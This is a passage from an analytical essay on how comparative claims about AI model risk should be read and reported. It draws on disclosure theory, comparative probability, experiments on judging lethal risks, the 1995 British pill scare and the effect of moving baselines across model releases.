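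Claims from speakers with an interest in the outcome are harder to interpret. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* develops an example of Yudkowsky's about a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, the listener should be 89% confident that the coin favours heads. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the listener's confidence should be about 6%.

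A developer might compare its model with a rival's on ten kinds of harm and publish three results, all in its own favour. Readers can't interpret them without knowing whether the developer chose the three before or after seeing the scores.

Developers can also choose which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The site allowed some companies to publish only their best score. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random error, the top score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the distortion. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen tried, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent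 ones. A developer could pick the best of many scores on a safety test in the same way.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards on. Those results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed its safeguards after release.

In theory, readers could treat every missing comparison as bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* models buyers who assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Sellers with the best withheld results then gain by publishing them, followed by those with the next best, until only sellers with the worst results have any reason to stay silent.

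Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested how 324 people disclose information and interpret silence. In each round a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or keep quiet, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses and receivers for more accurate ones. In theory everyone with a 2 or more should have revealed it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most with a 2 stayed silent, and they earned more by doing so because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Over 45 rounds, receivers learned to read silence correctly only in the version where they saw the true number after every round. People who read safety reports rarely get that kind of feedback, so they will probably make the same mistake.

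Silence is also harder to interpret when the speaker may not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the pressure to disclose then breaks down. This situation is realistic for AI, because developers leave many things unmeasured or unreported. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 developers' reports and found sparse coverage of effects such as bias and environmental cost. In interviews, developers gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators required them. A missing comparison may therefore mean a bad result, no test or little interest in reporting.

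A biased speaker's ranking can still be credible. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a professor who praises every student and so has little credibility. If the professor ranks two students instead, the ranking can be believable even if the professor would happily exaggerate about both, because raising one means lowering the other. Their *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* extends the result to show that an expert whose interests don't depend on the facts can always make some credible comparison.

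The argument weakens when the speaker gains much more from one item than from the other, as a salesperson does when one product pays a larger commission. Developers usually have more to gain from their newest model, so "our new model is safer than our old one" deserves some suspicion. Anthropic's April rating, which put the risk from Mythos Preview above that of previous models, went against this interest and is easier to believe, unless a reputation for powerful models is good for business. A developer's comparison of its own model with a competitor's is the least trustworthy, because the developer loses nothing by ranking the competitor's model as less safe.

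Yudkowsky also warns against using selective reporting as an excuse to ignore unwelcome claims. A true comparison from a speaker with a stake in the matter is still evidence, and someone who already knows the arguments on the other side has no reason to imagine that the speaker left out others.

### When the order is enough

If two models differ only in risk, a company should choose the safer one, whether the other is 1% or a thousand times more dangerous. This holds only if the order is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that B is 1.1 times as dangerous as A and a 20% chance that it is a hundredth as dangerous. B is probably more dangerous, but its expected risk is 0.88 times A's, so B is the better choice.

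An ordering sometimes settles whether a model meets a risk threshold. If A is over the limit, anything more dangerous is over it too, and if A is under the limit, anything less dangerous is also under it. The ordering doesn't settle the case where A is under the limit and B is more dangerous. In the table, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the listener knows A's risk and has a reliable claim that B is more dangerous. All the inputs are invented.

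| A's annual risk | Ratio at which B reaches the limit | Chance that B exceeds it, s = 1 | Chance that B exceeds it, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 4.6% | almost zero |
| 5 in 100,000 | 2 | 76% | 0.3% |
| 9 in 100,000 | 1.11 | 96% | 65% |

The claim has doubled every probability in the last two columns, but the large differences among those probabilities come from A's risk and from s. In the top row, a regulator who thinks the two models' risks could differ a hundredfold has to decide whether to accept a 4.6% chance of a breach, while one who knows that B is a minor update can approve it.

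Weighing risk against benefits also requires a magnitude. In an invented example, A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout, an expected harm of $1 million, and B would save its customers $20 million a year more than A. B is the better choice if it is less than 21 times as dangerous as A. With s = 1, there is an 81% chance that it is, but unlikely, very high ratios pull the average up to about 27, so B adds about $26 million a year in expected harm, more than it saves. With s = 0.1, the extra expected harm is only about $200,000 and B is clearly worth it, so two companies that assume different values of s could reason correctly from the same claim and make opposite decisions.

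The best way to divide a budget between two systems also depends on the ratio of their risks. Suppose a company has $10 million for safeguards, and each million spent on a system halves that system's remaining risk (again invented). The best split gives B $1 million more than A for every doubling in the ratio of B's risk to A's. B should get about $5.1 million if the ratio is 1.17, $6.1 million if it is 4.7 and $8.3 million if it is 91. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying on qualitative rankings partly because they can hide that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others.

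Even a correct priority list can lead to a bad budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that funding projects from the top of a list until the money runs out is inconsistent with getting the most benefit when the projects' results are uncertain but correlated. For example, a company can afford two of three monitoring tools, each with a 50% chance of working. The top two would each prevent $20 million in damage, but they use the same technique, so they work or fail together. The third would prevent $18 million and uses a different technique. Buying the top two prevents $20 million on average, with a 50% chance of preventing nothing. Replacing one of them with the third lowers the average to $19 million but halves the chance of preventing nothing. A cautious company would prefer the second plan, but would not arrive at it by buying from the top of the list.

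### Comparative probability

These calculations all need a curve of prior beliefs, and a listener may have no good grounds for choosing one. Some philosophers would object to requiring a curve, because they treat "more likely than" as the basic judgement and numbers as something people construct from many such judgements. *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) attributes this attitude to Keynes, de Finetti and Koopman. Koopman wrote in 1940 that qualitative comparisons express "the primordial intuition of probability", and that numbers can be derived from them only under very special conditions.

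Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the usual reasons for this view. People often have no opinion about which of two things is more likely, and when the evidence is thin they arguably shouldn't have one. But assigning a single number to each risk implies an opinion on every comparison. One alternative is to represent someone's beliefs by all the probability assignments that agree with the comparisons they accept.

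In Konek's example, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors, and the contestant thinks door a is more likely to have it than b, and b more likely than c. These comparisons fit probabilities of 34%, 33.5% and 32.5%, but also 90%, 9% and 1%. They establish only that a's probability is above one third, b's is below one half and c's is below one third.

"B is more dangerous than A" fits every ratio above 1, up to the point where B is certain to cause the harm. Someone who relies only on the ordering can't say whether B exceeds a limit that A meets, or put odds on it. The normal curve gives an answer, but only by adding an assumption about s. A reasonable compromise is to try several values of s that fit the evidence and see whether the decision changes. It might change in the top row of the threshold table, so the regulator needs to find out more about how far apart the models could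 be.

For an ordering to determine numbers, the comparisons must also be consistent with one another in a strong sense, and there must be enough of them.

De Finetti proposed some simple rules for consistency. Everything must be comparable, for instance, and if X is likelier than Y and Y is likelier than Z, then X must be likelier than Z. Adding the same separate possibility to both sides of a comparison must not change it. He conjectured that any ordering that obeys his rules would fit some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a case that works equally well for five possible causes of an accident, a to e, exactly one of which is the true one. Suppose an investigator makes three judgements:

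- d is likelier than "a or c";
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d";
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d".

Adding up the probabilities on each side and cancelling shows that "b or e" must be likelier than "a, c or d". But de Finetti's rules allow the investigator to hold the opposite view, in which case no set of probabilities matches all of the investigator's judgments.

In 1964 Scott replaced the rules with a stronger condition that rules out such cases. It applies to any two equally long lists of statements that contain the same number of truths whatever happens. If someone considers each statement on one list at least as likely as its partner on the other, they may not consider any of them strictly likelier. Konek explains that when there are finitely many possibilities and every pair of events has been ranked, some set of probabilities fits the ranking if and only if the ranking meets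 this condition and two trivial ones.

A consistent ordering guarantees only that at least one set of probabilities fits it. To narrow the choice, the ordering has to include many events with known probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000 numbered coupons provides such events. A risk ranked between drawing one of 632 specified coupons and drawing one of 633 must have a probability between 63.2% and 63.3%. With infinitely many events, a continuity condition and a requirement that every possible event can be split into smaller ones are enough to fix the probabilities exactly.

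There are about 23 doublings between a risk of 1 in 10 million and certainty, so an expert can place B's risk within a factor of two in five comparisons. The expert first compares B with a lottery that has odds of 1 in 3,000, then moves to one with higher or lower odds depending on the answer. Asking the expert for a ratio to A may be quicker. Comparing B with Model A can replace one of these lottery questions if someone knows A's risk. Otherwise, it shows only that B's risk is above some unknown value.

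## Whether to compare or to estimate each risk separately

A comparison conveys little when nobody knows the reference model's risk, so a speaker could instead estimate each system's risk directly. Lewis (2023) recommends something close to this in *Say how much, not more or less versus someone else*, an Effective Altruism Forum post criticizing words such as "overrated", "underrated" and "neglected".

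### Comparisons with other people's opinions

Calling something underrated combines a view of the thing with a guess about what others think of it. In Lewis's example, someone who calls forecasting underrated might rate it 8 out of 10 and believe others rate it 5. The listener hears neither number and may not know which other people the speaker means.

Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 2% chance that a new model will contribute to a serious cyberattack within a year. Anna's colleagues put the chance at 5%, so she calls the risk overrated. Ben's colleagues put it at 0.5%, so he calls it underrated. They seem to disagree, although their estimates are identical. Chloe puts the chance at 0.5% and believes most people would say 0.1%, so she also calls the risk underrated, although her estimate is a quarter of Ben's.

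Lewis recommends that people give their own estimate and, when they have a new argument, say how far it moves that estimate, such as by 5%, 50% or 99%. Lewis thinks people in serious disputes rarely disagree about whether a consideration matters or which way it points, and mostly disagree about how much it counts. Lewis allows exceptions for unimportant topics and for cases where the other side has already stated its position precisely, but otherwise advises people to cut the habit by about 90%.

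This objection applies less to "B is more dangerous than A", because the claim compares B with a model that people can test, not with an opinion that nobody has surveyed. If Anna and Ben both make the claim about the same models and the same harm, they agree on the order, whatever their colleagues think. But the listener still has no figure for A's risk. Lewis's objection applies in full to "more dangerous than expected", which looks like a comparison between models but compares a model with somebody's expectations.

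### The case for comparing

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Lewis's own advice was a comparison. He argued that a score out of 10 for how often people should state their own estimates would mean little, because nobody has a scale for that, but readers know roughly what they do now and can picture cutting it by 90%. This is a good point, and it also applies to "danger", which has no agreed unit. A company may learn more from "half as many harmful actions as the model you use now" than from "danger: 3 out of 10". But both useful comparisons, the 90% cut and the halving, give a size relative to a baseline the reader knows. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, took Lewis to be asking for more precise comparisons, not fewer.

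A commenter called jackva distinguished whether a statement is comparative from whether it depends on something hidden, two questions that Lewis had treated as one. If the problem is a hidden reference point, the speaker can name it. jackva added that decisions require comparisons anyway. People given two separate estimates will compare them, and if the estimates come from different methods, part of the gap between them may come from the methods.

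jackva also argued that relative knowledge is often firmer than absolute knowledge, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose an analyst expects between 1 and 100 serious attempts to black out a city next year, and thinks each attempt would succeed 1 time in 10,000 with Model A's help and 3 times in 10,000 with Model B's. The annual risk is then between 0.01% and 1% with A, and between 0.03% and 3% with B. Someone who saw only those two ranges might conclude that A could easily be the more dangerous model. Yet B is about three times as dangerous at every number of attempts, because the unknown number affects both models equally and cancels out of the ratio.

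Uncertainty cancels in a comparison only when both models' risks depend on the same unknown. If A's main danger is cyberattacks and B's is biological weapons, uncertainty about the number of hackers doesn't cancel, and the ratio is as uncertain as the two risks. Even a regulator who knew the ratio was 3 wouldn't know whether B's risk was 0.03% or 3%.

David T, another commenter, defended claims that give only a direction, because sometimes the direction is all that anyone knows. A reviewer who notices that a safety test left out skilled attackers can be fairly sure that the result understates the risk, without knowing by how much. David T thought that a made-up figure in such a case would pull readers' estimates towards it and make an opinion look like data. Expecting numbers from everyone would also keep people out of the discussion, and would let someone with an inflated estimate attack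 critics for lacking evidence for their own estimates.

The reviewer in this example is right not to invent a figure. A wide range, such as "between 1.1 and 10 times the measured risk", would still be more useful than saying only which system is more dangerous, if the reviewer can justify both ends. Experiments could test whether guessed numbers anchor readers and look too exact.

### Order and size in judgements of deadly risks

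*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well people compare risks, using 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. The participants were 111 people who answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon campus newspaper and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. For each pair, they marked which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, then wrote down how many times more likely it was. The true ratios, from official statistics, ranged from 1.25 to about 100,000.

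The students chose the right cause 71% of the time on average and the League members 77%. Participants could generally identify the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, but often failed when the gap was smaller. They were much worse at estimating how many times more common it was. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the students' estimates, an average suited to ratios.

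| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students who chose correctly | Students' average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | Diabetes | 1.4 | 99% | 356 |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Poisoning | Non-venomous animals | 20 | 95% | 17 |
| Asthma | Botulism | 920 | 59% | 1.5 |
| Stroke | Botulism | 102,000 | 96% | 106 |

Almost everyone knew that stroke kills more people than botulism, but the average estimate of the ratio was about a thousandth of the true figure. Almost everyone also knew that road accidents kill more people than diabetes, but the average estimate of that ratio was about 250 times too high. The typical student's estimates were off by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member's by 17.6.

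On average, the students judged accidents to be 26.3 times as common a cause of death as stroke, and stroke 10.5 times as common as emphysema. If their answers were consistent, they would judge accidents to be about 276 times as common as emphysema, and their average when they compared the two directly was 269. But stroke actually killed more people than accidents did. A set of comparisons can therefore pass the tests of consistency that de Finetti and Scott proposed and still be badly wrong. The League members also tended to misjudge the same pairs in the same direction as the students, so averaging over more people would not have removed the errors.

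The researchers attributed some of the errors to news coverage. In the local newspaper, homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. In a later experiment, they warned participants about such influences and asked them to improve on earlier answers, but the warning made no difference. People did better at comparing how often words appear in print, which they see every day. Experts on AI disasters have seen plenty of news coverage but have very little direct experience, so there is little reason to expect their ratios to be more accurate than the students'.

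In another experiment, a new group of 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause, and the researchers calculated ratios from those estimates. These ratios were closer to the truth than direct comparisons when the true ratio was below 10, but further from it when the true ratio was 10 or more. So an assessor judging two similar models has some reason to estimate each one's risk separately as a check, although deaths from familiar causes are an imperfect guide to AI.

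This experiment also supports David T on anchoring. The researchers told some participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Its starting figure was 50 times the other group's, but its typical estimate was only about twice as high. Both groups put deaths from heart disease below 26,000 a year, when the true figure was 738,000. Anchoring distorted these estimates much less than ignorance of the facts did. Both starting figures were roughly correct, so the experiment doesn't show how much a wild guess would shift people's estimates.

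### Pairs against scores

In research on other kinds of judgement, people make fewer mistakes when they compare items than when they score them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, or to pick which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the first group's numbers into orderings and counted the mistakes.

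Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% when people compared pairs and 46%, little better than guessing, when they estimated numbers. For people's ages in photographs, the rates were 13% and 17%. Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 84 seconds on the distance task, against 305 seconds for estimating. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, since the comparisons would then contain the same errors as the scores.

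A single comparison still carries at most one bit of information, as the earlier calculation showed, but many noisy comparisons can reveal the size of a gap. In the model that Shah and colleagues use, which dates back to the psychologist Thurstone, every item has a true score, and each judge sees the difference between two scores plus some random error. The chance that a judge picks B over A is

P(B over A) = Φ((w_B − w_A) / σ)

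where w_B and w_A are the true scores, σ is the typical size of the error and Φ gives the area under a normal curve up to that point. If 76% of judges pick B, the gap is about 0.7σ. If 98% do, it is about 2σ. Disagreement among the judges is what makes the gap measurable, because a unanimous vote shows only that the gap is large.

The model has two weaknesses as a way of measuring risk. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the overall level, and someone has to supply at least one absolute risk. The model also measures how big the gap looks to the judges, not how big it is. In the lethal-events study, 99% of students picked road accidents over diabetes and 96% picked stroke over botulism, so the model would infer a larger gap for the first pair, where the true ratio was 1.4, than for the second, where it was 102,000.

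Professionals can also benefit from comparing. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable* (Hoeijmakers, Martens et al., 2024), five radiologists and a trainee judged the quality of two sets of 50 abdominal scans. Each rated the scans from 1 to 5 and also ranked them by repeatedly choosing the better of two. A sorting method cut the comparisons from 1,225 to about 220 per set. The researchers measured agreement between observers on a scale where 1 is perfect.

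| Set of scans | Agreement with 1–5 ratings | Agreement with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Large differences in quality | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Small differences in quality | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Comparing scans in pairs helped most when the scans were similar. The observers used the rating scale in different ways, and one gave nearly every scan a 4 while ranking the same scans in a fairly stable order. When the observers judged the same scans again at least two weeks later, four of the six were more consistent with pairs than with ratings, one was about the same and one was less consistent. No correct ranking existed, so the study measured reliability, not accuracy.

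A safety team with several similar models could use this method to rank transcripts of the models' behaviour. The ranking might reveal differences that a five-point severity scale would hide, but it would not show on its own whether any of the models was safe to release.

### Whether guessed numbers mislead

Intelligence analysts have long shared David T's worry about false precision. The US National Intelligence Council once said it avoided numerical probabilities because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials and 3,017 online participants.

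In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. Some read the chances in words such as "likely", and others read them as percentages. Online participants who saw percentages were less supportive of acting, by 0.45 points on average. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, percentages lowered support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. In a survey of 208 officials, percentages made no clear difference to support for acting. If percentages created a false sense of rigour, they should have made people more willing to act, but there was no clear increase in any of these groups. Greater caution is not always wise, however.

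The second experiment found that people estimated less accurately when they used numbers than when they used phrases. Participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or a list of seven phrases. The researchers converted all the answers to a common scale and measured their errors. Officials who used percentages had errors 14% larger than those who used phrases, and for online participants the figure was 11%. With other ways of interpreting the phrases, the gap was between 4% and 11%.

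The cause was overconfidence. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from even odds, compared with 19 for the phrases. The weakest participants accounted for most of the loss, and the better half showed no significant difference. Training may also help. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found overwhelming overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced.

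These results favour asking people for numbers but doubting how confident they are in them. A reviewer who hears "B is five times as dangerous as A" should ask how low and how high the ratio could be, and should expect the first range given to be too narrow.

### How much precision forecasters can use

Friedman also studied whether more precise probabilities contain real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests.

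The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and checked whether this made it less accurate. With three categories, a forecast of 95% became 83.3%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the median increase in error across questions. "Superforecasters" are each year's top 2% of performers.

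| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with, but every group lost accuracy with two categories. Those categories amount to "more likely than not" and "less likely than not", which compare a probability with a known baseline of 50%. When nobody knows A's risk, "B is more dangerous than A" doesn't even have a known baseline.

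Forecasters did not need unusual mathematical ability to make useful fine distinctions. Education and numeracy predicted almost none of the variation in useful precision once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill, while practice, teamwork and a one-hour training session were all associated with greater useful precision.

The evidence is weakest for very small probabilities, which matter most for AI catastrophes. When the researchers looked only at forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding to seven categories slightly improved the median accuracy of forecasters as a whole, though it still made superforecasters less accurate. The forecasts also looked ahead only 76 days on average. A tournament of 380 questions can't show whether an event's chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, because either way it probably won't happen during the tournament. For risks that small, an assessor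 may be able to defend a ratio between the risks of two models that share the same unknowns, but will struggle to defend a precise figure for either one.

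## Missing and moving baselines

A roughly correct risk ratio can still mislead people who don't know the risk it multiplies. On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing the hormone desogestrel or gestodene carried about twice the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, as older pills. The media covered the warning heavily, and many women switched pills or stopped taking them.

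### The 1995 pill warning

In the newspaper article *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (1995), Calman, the government's Chief Medical Officer, repeated that the newer pills carried "twice the risk". Calman also wrote that the risks of all oral contraceptives were small and those of pregnancy far higher, and urged women to finish their current course and see a doctor about the options. The article gives no figure for any of these risks.

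According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, the medicines regulator had estimates for both kinds of pill by 13 October, six days before the announcement. The government published them that December in another answer (Hansard, 1995), with two more figures for comparison.

| Group | Clots per 100,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 5 |
| Taking an older, second-generation pill | 15 |
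| Taking a pill named in the warning | 30 |
| Pregnant | 60 |

The risk ratio between newer and older pills is 2, and the risk difference is 15 clots per 100,000 women a year, or one extra clot a year for about every 6,700 women who take a newer pill instead of an older one. On these figures, a woman who stopped taking a newer pill would cut her yearly risk from 30 in 100,000 to 5 if she avoided pregnancy, but double it to 60 if she became pregnant.

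The ratio is higher for marginal risk. Compared with taking no pill, the older pills add 10 clots per 100,000 women and the newer ones add 25, a ratio of 2.5. *Risk Communication*, an encyclopedia entry by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, uses the same figures for the two pills but gives the risk without any pill as 10 per 100,000, twice Hansard's figure. With that baseline, the older pills add 5 clots and the newer ones add 20, a ratio of 4.

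Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, used monthly records of births and abortions to estimate the warning's effects. To allow for seasonal variation, they compared the change around October 1995 with the change around October 1994. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by more than 9% and births by 6–7%. They found no comparable jump after October 1996 or 1997. The effects were largest among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. According to Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, there were about 26,000 additional conceptions and 13,600 additional abortions in the year after the warning.

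It is less clear how the warning led to the pregnancies. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, analysed prescriptions at 100 general practices. Six months after the warning, the proportion of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any pill had fallen by only 3.5%. Most of the change came from women switching pills. The share of pill users on third-generation pills, the kind named in the warning, fell from 53.4% to 18.1%, while the share on second-generation pills rose from 20.1% to 48.4%. Women already on the pill were no more likely to stop in those six months than in the same period a year earlier.

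Some women may have become pregnant while switching pills, since Martin and colleagues recommend that any future warning explain the risk of pill failure when women don't switch correctly. Others may never have started the pill. The Independent reported an Office for National Statistics study suggesting that one in twenty pill users may have stopped, and its author did not know whether the scare had put teenagers off the pill.

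Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the finding about clots, but large studies since then have again found more clots with the newer pills. In 1999 the regulator lowered its estimate only from 2 times to 1.7 times. The newer pills probably did carry a higher risk, and the estimated ratio was not far off.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer argue that women who knew the absolute numbers might have avoided many of the unwanted pregnancies. This is plausible, but no comparable group of women received the numbers, so the episode can't confirm it. Another problem with the release, which Calman admitted, was that broadcasters had the story early on 19 October, before all the doctors had received their letters. Some worried women would therefore have asked doctors who knew no more than they did.

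### Trials of relative and absolute figures

Experiments can isolate the effect of wording. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, surveyed 952 Michigan adults by telephone. Respondents were asked to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease and could take a daily medicine that would greatly reduce her chances. Of those surveyed, 66.8% said they would recommend the medicine.

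The interviewers then told a random half of the respondents that the medicine would also raise the friend's risk of breast cancer. Some heard that it would "double her risk", and others that the risk would go from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The share who recommended the medicine fell by more than two-thirds among those who heard "double", and by less among those who heard the absolute figures.

The other half heard that the medicine would reduce the friend's risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. Both versions made people more favorable to the medicine, with no clear difference between them. Hembroff and colleagues suggest that the absolute figures for heart disease roughly matched what people already assumed, whereas people tend to exaggerate the risk of cancer. Respondents who were given no baseline supplied their own, and people told that an AI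 model doubles the risk of some disaster would have to do the same.

All the respondents then heard the information they had missed. The medicine would prevent 30 cases of heart disease per 10,000 and cause 1 extra case of breast cancer per 10,000. Yet respondents who heard both effects as ratios recommended against the medicine about as often as those who had heard only about the cancer. Twice as many people recommended it when they heard both effects as absolute figures.

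Medical training doesn't remove the problem. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*, family doctors considered a drug for a hypothetical 55-year-old woman. In one group, 68% said they would use it to cut her risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years by 50%. In a second group, 18% said they would use it to raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both describe the same fall in risk, from 2% to 1%.

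That result also shows that a speaker can choose absolute figures that make a risk look small. A developer could play down a doubling of risk by saying that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe had fallen from 99.99% to 99.98% (invented figures). *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) describes a related practice called mismatched reporting, in which a speaker gives benefits as ratios and harms as absolute figures. Its example is an American body that credited a bowel-screening test with cutting the risk of death by 59%, but described the danger of a perforated bowel as about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. An AI company could do the same by advertising a 40% gain in productivity next to a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of a serious accident (also invented figures).

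Adding the baseline to a ratio may not be enough. In *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008) asked 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over whether they would take a drug that reduced their risk of a heart attack. A computer randomly chose the size of the reduction, from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points, and whether people were told that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. The second column of the table assumes that the drug reduces deaths in the same proportion as heart attacks.

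| Reduction in risk | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Would take the drug, baseline given | Would take the drug, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 4 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 6 | 63.8% | 56.5% |

A sixfold increase in the drug's benefit raised acceptance by only about 14 percentage points among people who knew the baseline and 9 points among those who didn't. Among those who knew the baseline, acceptance tended to rise with the benefit, but the trend was no longer significant once the researchers left out the 10% drug. Overall, 57% of people who knew the baseline accepted the drug, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Yet 76% of people said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a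 ratio.

The Danish result may differ from the Michigan survey's because Hembroff and colleagues gave people the risk with and without the medicine, while the Danes had to multiply a percentage by a baseline in their heads. The researchers offer another explanation. Everyone in the Danish study heard that their risk was "slightly increased", which may have served as a rough baseline for those who got no number.

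*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a consensus of 14 researchers, recommends giving the absolute risk of each option with the same denominator and, if possible, the difference between them. For the pill, that would be "15 in 100,000 women a year with the older pills and 30 in 100,000 with the newer ones, an increase of 15". *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a review of the experiments, concludes only that relative reductions may look larger and are likely to be more persuasive than absolute ones. It is uncertain whether they help people make the decisions that best fit their own values.

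### Small increases over many releases

The British regulator had a baseline it could have publicised in October 1995. AI developers often have none, so they compare each model with something else. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Unlike a past date, the previous model changes with every release.

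Suppose a company releases each new model only if it is at most 25% riskier than the last one. Each decision looks cautious, but after ten releases the risk could be about 9.3 times the original (1.25¹⁰). The 25% figure is invented for illustration.

| Increase allowed per release | Risk after ten releases | Releases until the risk is at least ten times the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 48 |
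| 10% | 2.6 times | 25 |
| 25% | 9.3 times | 11 |
| 50% | 58 times | 6 |

A claim such as "slightly higher than for the previous model" gives little information about how far the risk has moved from its starting level. If, for illustration, the risk started at 1 in 100,000 a year and the limit were 1 in 10,000, ten releases that each raised the risk by 25% would bring it to 9.3 in 100,000, just under the limit. An eleventh release with the same percentage increase would exceed it.

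Even if a company allows no increase in harmful behavior between releases, the rate can still drift upward, because tests miss small differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model takes a harmful action in 2% of tests, that the true rate rises by a quarter with every release, and that the company runs 1,000 tests on each model. The first two models would produce about 20 and 25 harmful actions. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that rise only about one time in five. There is roughly a 40% chance that none of the first three new models would look significantly worse than its predecessor, although the true rate would have nearly doubled by then. Comparing the third new model directly with the original would detect the increase about 80% of the time.

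This is a good reason to keep an old model, or its test results, as a fixed reference. The company can still compare each release with the last one to help work out which change caused a problem, and add a second comparison with the fixed model. The old results are useful only if the tests stay the same, which is hard when the tests become too easy for newer models.

A moving baseline can become safer over time. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If railways get safer, the standard for the next railway rises. The rule benefits the public when the reference is the best existing system and regulators can measure safety well. If the reference is just the most recent system, one bad system lowers the standard for its successors.

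### Clearance by comparison

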